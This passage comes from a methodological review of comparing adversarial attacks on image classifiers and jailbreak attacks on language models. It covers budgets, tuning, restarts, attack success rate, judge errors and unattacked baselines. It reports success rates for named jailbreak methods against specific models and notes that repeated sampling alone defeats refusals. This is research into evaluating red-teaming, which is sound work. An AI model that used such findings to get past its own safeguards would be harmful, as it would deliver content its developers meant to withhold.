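Differences between implementations were sometimes as large as differences between attacks. The two CIFAR-10 scores for APGD given earlier, 90.9% and 26%, came from versions with one and five random starts respectively. The extra starts used up passes at one size of permitted set, so the program stopped before it tried smaller sets. This is a defect under the benchmark's rules, but five starts might have helped in a comparison with a fixed permitted set. On ImageNet, two versions of APGD scored 97% and 39.1% when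 the limit applied to each pixel. They used different losses by default, which may explain the gap, but Cinà and colleagues did not test the effect of the loss separately.

Similar problems affect attacks on language models. *AdversariaLLM* corrected how existing software splits text into tokens and how it checks whether an attacker could type the resulting input. With the same model, requests and attack algorithm, these corrections raised the success rate by up to 28%. A comparison should therefore name the software version of each attack and, where possible, check an older attack against its original code.

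Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, identify two limits of *AttackBench*. It tests attacks one at a time, although attacks that fail on different images may work better together. It also gives every attack the same cap on passes, although some stop improving long before they reach it. *Adversarial Frontiers* therefore divides one total budget among several attacks, repeatedly adding the allocation that improves the average score most per pass. Some attacks received only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 passes.

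The combinations were compared with AutoAttack on 13 models that had not been used to build them. With changes measured by straight-line distance, a combination limited to 4,000 passes did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. With changes measured by their sum, the combinations did at least as well on 8 models with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. The straight-line result at 4,000 passes is stronger evidence of efficiency, because a limit of 12,000 may give the combinations more computation than AutoAttack. Equal caps are still appropriate for choosing between two single attacks, but they do not show how best to spend a budget on both.

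### Curves of result against budget

A fair cap can still be misleading if the ranking changes just above or below it. Suppose attack A succeeds on 40% of examples after 500 queries and 60% after 5,000, while attack B succeeds on 25% and 80%. The choice of cap then determines which attack looks better. Plotting success against budget shows both results and the point where the curves cross.

The plot also shows whether the attacks have finished improving. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting success against iterations for at least a few inputs and continuing until the curve levels off. A quick check is to double the number of iterations and see whether the attack finds more errors. If neither attack does, the comparison reflects what they can eventually find. If only one still does, it may just be slower.

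Attacks also differ in how large a change they need. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed considering success rate, size of change and number of queries together. It showed that two common gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 swapped rank as the permitted change grew, with their success-rate curves crossing near 100%. Two correct tests of the same attacks could therefore rank them in opposite orders if they permitted different sizes of change.

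Their method divides a range of perturbation sizes into equal parts and tries several settings of each attack. It keeps each attack's best result in each part, then joins the points or fits a smooth curve. If one attack's curve is better throughout, that attack is better. If the curves cross, the area under each curve gives an overall score. In practice, they plotted only two of the three measures (success, size and queries) at a time. For attacks that can see the model's output probabilities, they held size nearly constant and plotted success against queries. For attacks that start from an input the model already misclassifies, success was always close to 100%, so they plotted size against queries.

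The area is not fully objective because it depends on the chosen range. A wide range in which both attacks succeed almost everywhere adds nearly the same area to both and makes the difference look small. Keeping the best of several settings in each part of the range also favours the attack with more settings to try. The curves are more informative than the areas if both attacks were tuned equally.

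### Tuning both attacks

The researchers who propose an attack have usually spent months tuning it. If they compare it with an older attack at its default settings, some of the measured gain may come from the tuning. Even a good attack can have poor default settings, because its inventors chose them for the models of the time. Carlini and colleagues warn that different settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude.

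*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) compared an automatic search over four well-known attacks and their settings with the best of the same four attacks at a library's default settings. The search lowered the models' measured accuracy by 5.5% on average and by up to 17.3%. The attacks it found typically used steps of size 0.1 instead of 1/40, and at least 60 steps instead of 40, so part of the improvement came from a larger budget.

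Attacks also differ in how much tuning they need. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, 2019) ran their new attacks and two older ones with eight settings and five repetitions each. With one setting instead of eight, all the attacks did about 4% worse. When each attack used the same setting for every model, C&W, one of the older attacks, did a further 16% worse, while the new attacks did no worse. Comparing the attacks this way would have favoured the new ones. That may be fair for a user who has no time to tune, but it does not show which attack finds smaller changes when properly tuned.

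Some researchers tune the older attack themselves. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) compared its attack with a rival called Bandits, whose inventors had given settings for causing any error but not for causing a chosen one. The researchers tried 20 combinations of two settings and used one with the best success rate and a low query count. They also plotted the mean and spread of each attack's success rate across settings, at every query limit, so readers can see how the attacks perform without good tuning as well as with it.

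Tuning creates a second problem, because the best of many results is partly lucky. Suppose 20 settings of an attack all have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each on a separate set of 100 examples. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 59% on average. If all the settings are tested on the same examples, their results tend to rise and fall together, so the highest rate is still inflated, but by less.

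Held-out examples remove this inflation if the researcher fixes the settings before testing on them. *Claudini*, for example, gave each of 25 older attacks 100 tuning trials under a fixed FLOP budget. As the trials went on, the best loss on the tuning targets kept improving, but the loss on held-out targets stopped improving.

Held-out examples do not correct for unequal effort, because an older attack with a badly chosen step size will do badly on them too. Both attacks need the same number of tuning trials, the same computation per trial and a comparable range of settings, since 20 trials of useless values will not find a good one. Each model may also need its own tuning. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of 13 defended models, even though most of the developers had already tested their models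 with attacks designed for the defence. They concluded that attacks always need adjusting to the model at hand.

A one-off search for good settings is separate from the budget for each run. If the attack repeats the search on every example, as C&W does, the search counts toward that budget. Otherwise a researcher could get around any cap by moving most of the attack's computation into tuning.

### Restarts and repeats

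A researcher can run an attack several times on the same example, either as restarts or as repeats. With restarts, the attack keeps its best result, so all the runs count towards its budget. With repeats, the researcher averages the results to measure the attack's performance more precisely, so the extra runs do not count. Ten restarts of 100 steps should therefore be compared with one run of 1,000 steps, or with another attack given the same ten restarts.

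*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the often-repeated advice to use at least ten random starts per example. Carlini and colleagues base this on earlier work that found the number effective. They add that random starts are not always necessary, but that researchers should check at least once whether they change the results. The advice is about finding errors that a single run would miss, not about how many examples a comparison needs.

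The ablation by Brendel and colleagues supports using several runs. Cutting the settings from eight to one worsened the results by about 4%, and also cutting the repetitions from five to one worsened them by 15% to 19% in total. The repetitions acted as restarts because the experiment kept the smallest change found in any run. However, AutoAttack's random offsets made almost no difference in the earlier tests by Melis and colleagues, so ten restarts is a reasonable number to try but not a rule for every attack. Extra restarts can raise the highest loss found but never lower it, which is another reason to give both attacks the same budget.

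### How many starting points and how many repeats

Repeating an attack from the same starting point is useful only if the attack involves randomness, for example in how it picks candidate edits. A deterministic attack would return the same result each time.

Suppose that a researcher runs attacks A and B from *n* starting points, with *r* repeats of each, and records the difference in their best losses. The difference varies for two reasons. Some starting points suit A better than others do, which gives a between-start variance σ²_b. The random choices of both attacks add a within-start variance σ²_w. Averaging the *r* repeats at one starting point leaves a variance of σ²_b + σ²_w/*r*, since repeats average out only the random choices. Averaging over *n* independent starting points then divides the whole expression by *n*:

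variance of the mean difference = σ²_b/*n* + σ²_w/(*nr*)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. With σ²_b = 0.04 and σ²_w = 0.09, here is what 100 runs per attack achieve:

| Starting points | Repeats | Between-start part | Within-start part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0009 | 0.070 |

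Every row has the same total number of runs, so the within-start part is the same throughout. The between-start part shrinks as the number of starting points grows, so for a fixed number of runs, new starting points are always at least as good as repeats. With 50 starting points, even unlimited repeats could not bring the standard error below √0.0008, or about 0.028.

Repeats make more sense when starting points take a lot of work to create, as when a person has to write and check each test request. If creating a new starting point takes *c* times the resources of one run of both attacks, the most efficient number of repeats is about √(*c*σ²_w/σ²_b). With the variances above and *c* = 4, this gives three repeats. A few repeats are also useful in a pilot study, because the two variances can't be estimated separately from only one run per starting point.

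A common mistake is to treat all the runs as independent. In the last row of the table, this would give a standard error of about √(0.13/100), or 0.036, when the true value is 0.070, so the error bars would be about half as wide as they should be.

### Resampling whole starting points

The bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval that avoids this mistake. It imitates drawing new sets of starting points by resampling the ones the researcher already has:

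1. Draw *n* starting points at random from the original *n*, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each one drawn, keep all the runs of both attacks together.
3. Calculate the mean difference between the attacks.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Repeats from one starting point share its peculiarities, so they should be kept together. This also keeps the attacks paired, so variation in difficulty that affects both equally cancels out.

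In the invented table at the beginning, attack A's average loss over ten starting points was 0.321 higher than B's. The bootstrap gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 1.4 for this difference, so the data do not establish that A's average would be higher on new starting points. About 35% of the resamples leave out starting point 10, where A reached a loss of 6.00, and B has the higher average in nearly all of these. Even this wide interval may be too narrow, because the bootstrap only reuses the ten starting points in the table, which are too few to show how often such extreme results occur.

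Readers should check what was resampled to produce an interval. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each attack with 10 random seeds on 200 test requests, resampled the requests 1,000 times, and then combined the results across seeds. For the gradient attack on the 7-billion-parameter model, they report a success rate of 73%, ±1 percentage point. Even 2,000 independent trials would give about ±2 points, so the reported interval seems to reflect mainly the variation between seeds on the same 200 requests. It is suitable for a claim about those requests, but the interval for other requests of the same kind could be as wide as ±6 points, depending on how much the requests differ in difficulty.

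## Attack success rate

In the invented table at the beginning, attack B succeeds from eight of the ten starting points and attack A from five. When each photograph gets one run and there is a clear rule for what counts as an error, the attack success rate (ASR) needs little more explanation. But attacks on language models often make many attempts at the same request, and a judge has to grade the replies, so the same ASR can mean different things in two papers.

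Most recent research on these problems uses language models, many of them old. Llama 2 and Vicuna, which appear repeatedly below, date from 2023. Attack success rates against these models show how measurement choices change a result, but they are a poor guide to how robust current models are.

### A share of goals

Despite its name, ASR is usually a share of goals and not of attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. A goal is one thing the attacker wants, such as a wrong label for a particular photograph or a forbidden answer to a particular request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition like this, for *n* goals and up to *K* attempts at each:

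ASR = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[ *J*(*q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one *t* ≤ *K* ]

Here *q*ᵢ is goal *i*, *y*ᵢₜ is the model's reply on attempt *t*, and *J* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. The bracket equals 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise.

The rule for combining attempts can change the result a great deal. Suppose an attack comes with three prompt templates, and a researcher tries each of them once on four requests:

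| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | success | success | failure | failure |
| Template 2 | failure | success | success | failure |
| Template 3 | failure | failure | success | failure |

At least three percentages could appear in a paper as the ASR:

- Five of the 12 attempts succeeded, or 42%. This estimates the chance that a template picked at random works on a new request at the first try.
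- The best single template succeeded on two of the four requests, or 50%. This estimates how well one fixed template works, though it will tend to be too high if the researcher picked the template on the same requests.
- At least one template succeeded on three of the four requests, or 75%. This estimates how often an attacker who tries all three will get what they want.

The 50% figure is a maximum of averages, and the 75% figure is an average of maximums, which is always at least as large. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the name "Top-1" for both.

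The estimand also depends on where the goals come from. Some papers report a higher ASR for requests about one kind of harm than another and conclude that the model is more vulnerable to the first kind. Chouldechova and colleagues object that nobody has matched the difficulty of the two lists, so the higher ASR may only mean that those requests were easier. The comparison would make sense if each list were a sample of the requests that real users send.

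### How repeated attempts raise the rate

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

For an attack with a 1% chance per attempt, this gives:

| Attempts (*K*) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 392 | 98% |

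A researcher can make a nearly useless attack look excellent by allowing more attempts, if the attack or the model's replies involve some randomness.

The formula applies to one goal at a time, and putting an average *p* into it can give a badly wrong result. For example, an attack that always succeeds on 20% of goals and never on the rest has an ASR of 20% for any number of attempts, but the formula with *p* = 0.2 gives nearly 100% after 50. A second attack with a 5% chance on every goal has an ASR of only 5% after one attempt, but it overtakes the first at the fifth attempt and reaches 92% after 50. The formula also fails for attacks that learn from earlier attempts, because those attempts aren't independent.

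The number of replies sampled per request can also change how target models rank. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, one attack succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B with one reply per request. With 50 replies, it succeeded on 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when they changed how many attempts each was allowed. They tested eight attacks on three small models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, and another called DeepInception had 32%. But the rewriting attack was allowed five searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception was allowed a single reply. When the researchers gave DeepInception five replies and cut the rewriting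 attack to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%.

With 50 requests, a rate of 64% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain changes this large. But the experiment doesn't show that the number of replies alone caused them. Rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, and because it still made some calls to the model, its computation still differed from DeepInception's. Nguyen and colleagues ran the whole experiment only once and don't claim statistical significance.

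### Comparing 392 attempts with one

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 0.89, and an older attack, GCG, had 0.31. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request to produce one final prompt, and the model replied to it once. Generation Exploitation used 49 settings for how the model samples words and collected eight replies under each, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of these, and the judge graded that one.

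One number therefore estimates the chance of success with a single reply, while the other estimates something close to the chance that at least one of 392 replies succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample of patients would not fix. They suggest that a better comparison would also give GCG 392 chances, by grading replies to 392 of the 500 prompts it produced on the way to the final one. Without such a comparison, the published figures don't show which attack is more effective.

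From cases like this they derive two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison:

- *Conceptual coherence*: the two estimands must be quantities that are worth comparing for the claim at hand. The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 fails here.
- *Measurement validity*: each ASR must be an accurate measurement of its estimand. An unreliable judge or a badly chosen set of requests can break this condition even when both attacks have the same number of attempts.

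They also tested how much of Generation Exploitation's success came from the number of attempts, by taking 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 sampling settings. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the single-reply ASR stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies was much higher under settings that made the replies more varied. These settings lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small value for others, and 49 attempts are enough to turn many small chances into successes. The settings therefore mattered mainly when the best of many replies was counted.

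The same kind of problem arose earlier with attacks on images. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 16/255 should succeed more often than one limited to 8/255, and causing any wrong label is easier than causing a particular one. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 20 attacks that work without access to the model's internals and proposed a framework for deciding when success rates from papers with different constraints are comparable.

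### Reporting the rate across an attack's settings

Even with equal attempts, a single ASR describes an attack under one group of settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that papers list the ASR for every setting tested and add two summaries. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting is above the average one:

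VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. They tested two attacks on Mistral-7B, each with 100 requests:

| Attack | Settings tested | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Bijection learning | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |

Reporting only the best setting would put bijection learning ahead of PAIR, 81% to 69%, although PAIR has a much higher mean. Maple and colleagues agree that the best ASR is worth reporting, but they argue that it doesn't fully represent what an attacker can do, since a real attacker can try several settings on the same request. The best single setting then understates the danger, because other settings may succeed where it fails.

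This is a good reason to publish the full list of results, but both summaries need care. The mean depends on which settings the researcher includes. Adding nine useless settings to the PAIR test would halve its mean and raise its VSM to about 0.71 without changing the attack. In the bijection test, 30 of the 36 settings scored 28% or less, and the other six scored between 49% and 81%. An attacker would soon stop using the 30 weaker settings, so the 15.9% mean is the success rate to expect from picking settings blindly.

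Union coverage has the opposite problem, since extra settings can raise it but never lower it. It counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, and bijection learning gets 36 attempts per request. It also doesn't prove that different settings work on different requests. PAIR's three templates together cover 88% of requests, and the best one scored 69%. If every request were equally hard and the runs were independent, three runs of the best template would cover 1 − 0.31³, or 97%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but Maple and colleagues ran each setting only once and can't separate the benefit of new templates from the benefit of trying again. A fair test would compare the three templates with three runs of the best one.

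### Errors made by the judge

The judge's mistakes also affect the ASR. Let α be the true success rate, the share of goals on which the attack really succeeds, with one reply per goal. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes.

The judge can record a success in two ways. The reply may be a real success that the judge recognises, which has probability TPR · α. Or it may be a failure that the judge gets wrong, which has probability FPR · (1 − α). Adding the two gives the expected ASR:

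E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can create a difference where none exists. In their example, an attack has a true success rate of 0.5 on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. These error rates produce their figures:

| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
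| System A | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge more often wrongly counts its replies as successes. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't solve this problem, and neither does checking the judge's overall accuracy. The same problem can arise when comparing two attacks on one system, because some attacks often produce confused or invented answers, which common judges tend to mistake for successes.

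If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both attacks, the expected difference between their ASRs is (TPR − FPR) times the true difference. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, true rates of 0.6 and 0.4 give expected ASRs of 0.66 and 0.54. The better attack still leads, but by 12 points instead of 20. If the TPR or FPR differs between the attacks, the judge's errors can also create a difference where none exists or reverse a real one.

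Researchers can correct for known errors by solving the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5, the correct value. The correction requires people to label a sample of replies separately for each attack and each system. It also becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies any error in estimating them.

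In practice, judges disagree enough to change how models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one paper in which an attack's ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a language model judge.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges across all eight of their attacks. Keyword matching counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The second judge was a classifier trained on human preferences between replies. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, with written instructions to score whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. Each attack had 150 cases, from 50 requests on three models:

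| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The attack that uses low-resource languages came first under keyword matching and last under the model judge. Vicuna's replies suggest why, since 31 of the 50 final ones only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted these as successes because they contained no refusal, but they didn't answer the request. If success means useful help with a harmful task, keyword matching is clearly measuring the wrong thing here.

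The other disagreements are harder to interpret. The classifier was much stricter than the model judge on DeepInception and much more lenient on low-resource languages. The judges may have used different definitions of success, or applied the same definition but made different errors. Nobody has checked the model judge against human labels in this setting. The same model also helped write the persuasive prompts, which received its highest scores, so it may have favoured replies to its own wording.

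The more attempts an attack makes at a goal, the more likely the judge is to record a false success. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes. If an attack fails all 50 of its attempts at each goal, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will still record a success on about 39.5% of the goals (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A judge that seems excellent on single replies may therefore be unusable when any success in 50 attempts counts, so researchers should check it with the same number of attempts as the attack uses.

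### The unattacked baseline

Even before an attack, a language model answers some harmful requests, just as a classifier mislabels some photographs. Papers should therefore report the baseline, the rate at which the model answers unmodified harmful requests, next to the ASR.

In the results from Nguyen and colleagues, the model judge counted 24% of Vicuna's responses to the unmodified requests as successes. Two of the eight attacks scored 34%, only 10 percentage points above that baseline. The low-resource language attack scored 6%, so by this judge's standard it did worse than no attack.

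The baseline should also have as many attempts as the attack. A study of 17 attacks gave each about 50 attempts per request but gave the unmodified requests only one. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best attack scored 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to this model 50 times each, using a sampling setting that makes replies highly varied, and at least one attempt succeeded for 0.83 of the requests. They had to use a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't directly comparable. Still, most of the other attacks scored below 0.6 on this model, so repeating the request may have matched or beaten many of them.

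Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2-7B, generating 100 replies to each of their 50 unmodified requests at an ordinary sampling setting. In the main experiment, with one reply each, none of these requests had succeeded under any of the three judges. With 100 replies, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. One of the researchers read the replies and estimated a rate of about 42%, without a formal standard for success. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request, so the results reflect both the number of attempts and the leniency of the judge.

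A very high baseline can also mean that the goals are badly chosen and include harmless requests, which a model can answer without failing. In the study of 17 attacks, some categories of supposedly forbidden requests had baselines of 0.8 to 0.94. Chouldechova and colleagues found requests such as how to use adult dating apps successfully, which do not violate the companies' policies on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one to be clearly against the policy, seven borderline and two clearly harmless.

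*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test with a no-attack baseline. MLCommons is an industry and academic consortium that develops benchmarks. The benchmark sends 264 requests to eight openly available models, first unchanged and then altered by known attacks, and the same judges grade both sets of replies. Its main measure, the resilience gap, is the share of safe replies without an attack minus the share with one. Across all models and 11 attacks, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

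The average does not show how much the gap differed between models. It was about 21 points on average for the three smaller models and near zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. They may have refused because they recognised the form of an attack, or they may have failed to understand the altered request. The judges may also have made different errors on the two sets of replies. According to the benchmark, its judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe, which matters most when the true rates are as low as these.

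A gap is also a net figure, so an 8-point rise could come from an attack that adds 8 successes per 100 requests and loses none, or from one that adds 20 and loses 12. Publishing the result for each request would show which. Both rates also apply only to selected requests, since the organisers kept those that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely and most of the others had handled safely. The 11.08% is therefore not these models' general rate of unsafe answers.

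The benchmark's developers could not always reproduce the ASRs in the papers that introduced the attacks. One reason is that the papers defined success differently. Some counted any reply that didn't refuse, some required a real attempt to answer, and others required a reply that achieved the harmful purpose. Another reason is that some attacks were several years old, and their original target models may have been easier to break. An ASR copied from an old paper is therefore a poor baseline for a new attack. A fair comparison requires running both attacks on the same model with the same judge.

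### What a threshold discards

An ASR counts each result as a success or a failure and ignores the size of the loss. In the invented table, a loss above 0.693 means a wrong label, so a loss of 0.70 would count the same as attack A's 6.00, even though the model gives the correct label a probability of about 50% in the first case and 0.25% in the second. Similarly, attack A's losses of 0.55 at starting point 9 and 0.30 at starting point 1 both count as failures, although only the first came fairly close to success.

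The ranking can also depend on the threshold. At a loss threshold of 0.693, B leads by 8 successes to 5. At 1.15, A and B have one success each, and at 1.25, A leads by 1 to 0. For a classifier, 0.693 has a clear meaning because the predicted label changes there. For a judge that scores replies from 0 to 1, the usual cut-off of 0.5 is only a convention, so a comparison should show whether the ranking stays the same at, say, 0.4 and 0.6.

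ASR can't rank two attacks that both score 0% or both score 100%, even if one is better. An attack with a true success rate of 6% will fail on all of 50 independent goals about 5% of the time, so an attack that scores 0 of 50 may still work sometimes. One attack may also be raising the loss steadily without reaching the threshold while another makes no progress, and only the losses would show this difference.

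Two attacks that break every example may still differ greatly in how easily they do it. A researcher can separate them by making the test harder, with a smaller permitted set, a lower budget or a more robust model. The harder test measures something slightly different, so the paper should report both results. The researcher should choose the new limits using a pilot test on other examples.

Two attacks with equal mid-range success rates can also differ in which goals they succeed on. If each succeeds on 60 of 100 goals, they may succeed on the same 60, or they may share only 20 and together cover all 100. This difference matters to a tester who can run both.

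### When success rate is the right measure

ASR is the best of the four summaries for measuring how often an attack makes the model fail, provided every failure matters about equally, as it does to the owner of a spam filter.

Attack success rate is also useful when the attacks maximise different losses. If one attack raises cross-entropy and another widens the gap between the scores of two classes, their average losses can't be compared, but a tester can still compare how often each attack causes a wrong label. For language models, the loss is often only a proxy, and a judge's verdict on the full reply is usually closer to what the tester cares about.

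ASR is also resistant to extreme results. If A's loss of 6.00 had been 60, its average loss would have risen from 1.176 to 6.576, but its success rate would still have been 5 of 10.

Attack success rate is a poor way to decide which attack is the better optimiser, because it doesn't measure how far past the threshold, or how far short of it, an attack gets. It also can't show how bad the worst failure is.

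A reported ASR should come with the number of goals and their source, the number of attempts per goal, the rule for combining those attempts, the definition of success, the judge's error rates for each attack, and the success rate without an attack over the same number of attempts. When two attacks are run on the same goals, the results for each goal should also be available, because a significance test should use those pairs, much as a head-to-head count does.

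## Maximum loss found

"Maximum loss" can mean the highest loss within one run or the highest over all runs. Each entry in the invented table at the beginning is the highest loss that one run reached. The highest over each attack's ten runs is 6.00 for attack A and 1.20 for attack B.

### The best step and the last step

An attack run produces a loss at every step, and a researcher can record either the highest loss or the last. The two may differ because an attack with large steps can overshoot a peak. Suppose one attack's losses over five steps are 0.40, 0.95, 1.30, 0.90 and 1.20, while another's rise steadily from 0.50 to 1.25. The first attack is ahead if the researcher compares highest losses (1.30 against 1.25) but behind if they compare last losses (1.20 against 1.25).

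If the attacker can compute the target model's loss, recording the best step is usually right, because the attacker can choose that step's input over the last one. But some attackers prepare an input on a copy of the target and never see the target's loss. Recording the best step on the target would then credit the attack with a choice the attacker couldn't have made. In either case, the same rule should apply to both attacks being compared.

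Gowal and colleagues describe a procedure that keeps the best input found over all steps and restarts. It uses one loss to choose the direction of each step and can use a different one to decide which input to keep. If the second loss only records whether the classifier is wrong, the program can stop at the first error. This saves computation, but in a two-class classifier the cross-entropy may then be barely above 0.693, even if further steps would have raised it to 3. Anyone comparing maximum losses should turn off early stopping for both attacks.

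### A lower bound on the worst case

The maximum over all runs, like each entry in the table, is only a lower bound on the highest possible loss. Attack A's result proves that some permitted input gives a loss of at least 6.00. Attack B's result proves this only for a loss of 1.20, and is no evidence that the model is safe from higher losses.

The maximum loss found is useful when one failure settles the question. Suppose a developer promises that a classifier will never give the correct label a probability below 1%, which corresponds to a loss of about 4.6. Attack A's result at starting point 10 disproves the promise, regardless of the results at the other nine. No number of failed searches could prove it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because establishing it means showing that no attack works.

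A tester with this purpose can run both attacks and report the higher loss. The report should include the input that produced it, so that anyone with the model can check the loss without repeating the search.

Carlini and colleagues define the worst-case loss as the highest possible loss for each example, averaged over examples, so the maximum over all runs is not an estimate of it. The average of a column in the table is a closer match than the column's highest entry.

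### How the maximum misleads as a score

Extra runs can only raise the maximum, so an attack can look better just because it had more starts. Suppose the same attack is run from 100 starting points in one test and 10 in another, all drawn independently from the same distribution. Each of the 110 runs is equally likely to produce the highest loss, so the larger batch contains the overall maximum with probability 100/110, or about 91%.

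The increase in maximum loss that an attack gets just from having more runs depends on how much the losses vary. If they follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected maximum is about 1.31 for 10 runs and 1.50 for 100. Equal budgets prevent this problem when they give both attacks the same number of runs.

Even with equal numbers of runs, which attack has the higher maximum loss can depend on a single starting point. Without starting point 10, attack A's maximum falls from 6.00 to 1.05 and attack B's from 1.20 to 1.10, so B's is higher. Nothing in attack A's other nine runs suggests that it can reach 6.00, and it's impossible to tell from the table whether it would do so again from new starting points.

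### When the loss contains noise

Some models add random noise to their inputs or internal calculations, so the same input gives a different loss each time. Picking the highest measurement then favours inputs where the noise happened to raise the loss. For example, suppose an attack produces 50 inputs that all have a true loss of 1.0, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the 50 measurements will be about 1.45 on average.

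The researcher can correct for this by measuring the winning input again, preferably many times, and reporting the average of only the new measurements. In this example the average would be close to 1.0. Remeasuring several of the inputs with the highest measured losses from each attack is better, because the input with the highest true loss may have come second or third. If the researcher then picks the highest of the new averages, some selection bias returns, so the final winner needs one more set of measurements.

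*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a similar problem with a randomised classifier that can reject an input rather than label it. If a tester submits the same unaltered image often enough, the classifier will probably reject it at least once. A long series of attacks on one image can therefore lower the measured accuracy even if the attacks have no effect. The paper instead uses a hypothesis test and reports the probability of a correct prediction.

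If a real attacker can resubmit an input until it works, a lucky draw matters, and the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts rather than the highest noisy loss.

### Reporting the mean or the best of several runs

Researchers in evolutionary computation, which studies search methods inspired by natural selection, have also debated whether to report the best result. Their algorithms use chance, so repeated runs on the same problem give different answers. In 2002, Eiben and Jelasity recommended reporting the best result of several runs. Ivković, Jakobović and Golub (2016) explain in *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation* that this is the result the user wants. For example, someone planning a delivery route can run the program ten times and use the shortest route, so they don't need the average length.

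Birattari and Dorigo (2007) tried to refute this argument in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*. Their objection, as Ivković and colleagues summarise it, is that another researcher can't reproduce the best result, so it can't measure the algorithm's performance. They recommended the mean, but accepted that a proper method should allow for the common practice of running an algorithm several times.

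The objection works well against a single record, such as attack A's 6.00, but it is less convincing against the procedure of running an attack ten times and keeping the best result. That procedure is itself an attack, and a researcher can repeat it to measure its average performance, which others can reproduce.

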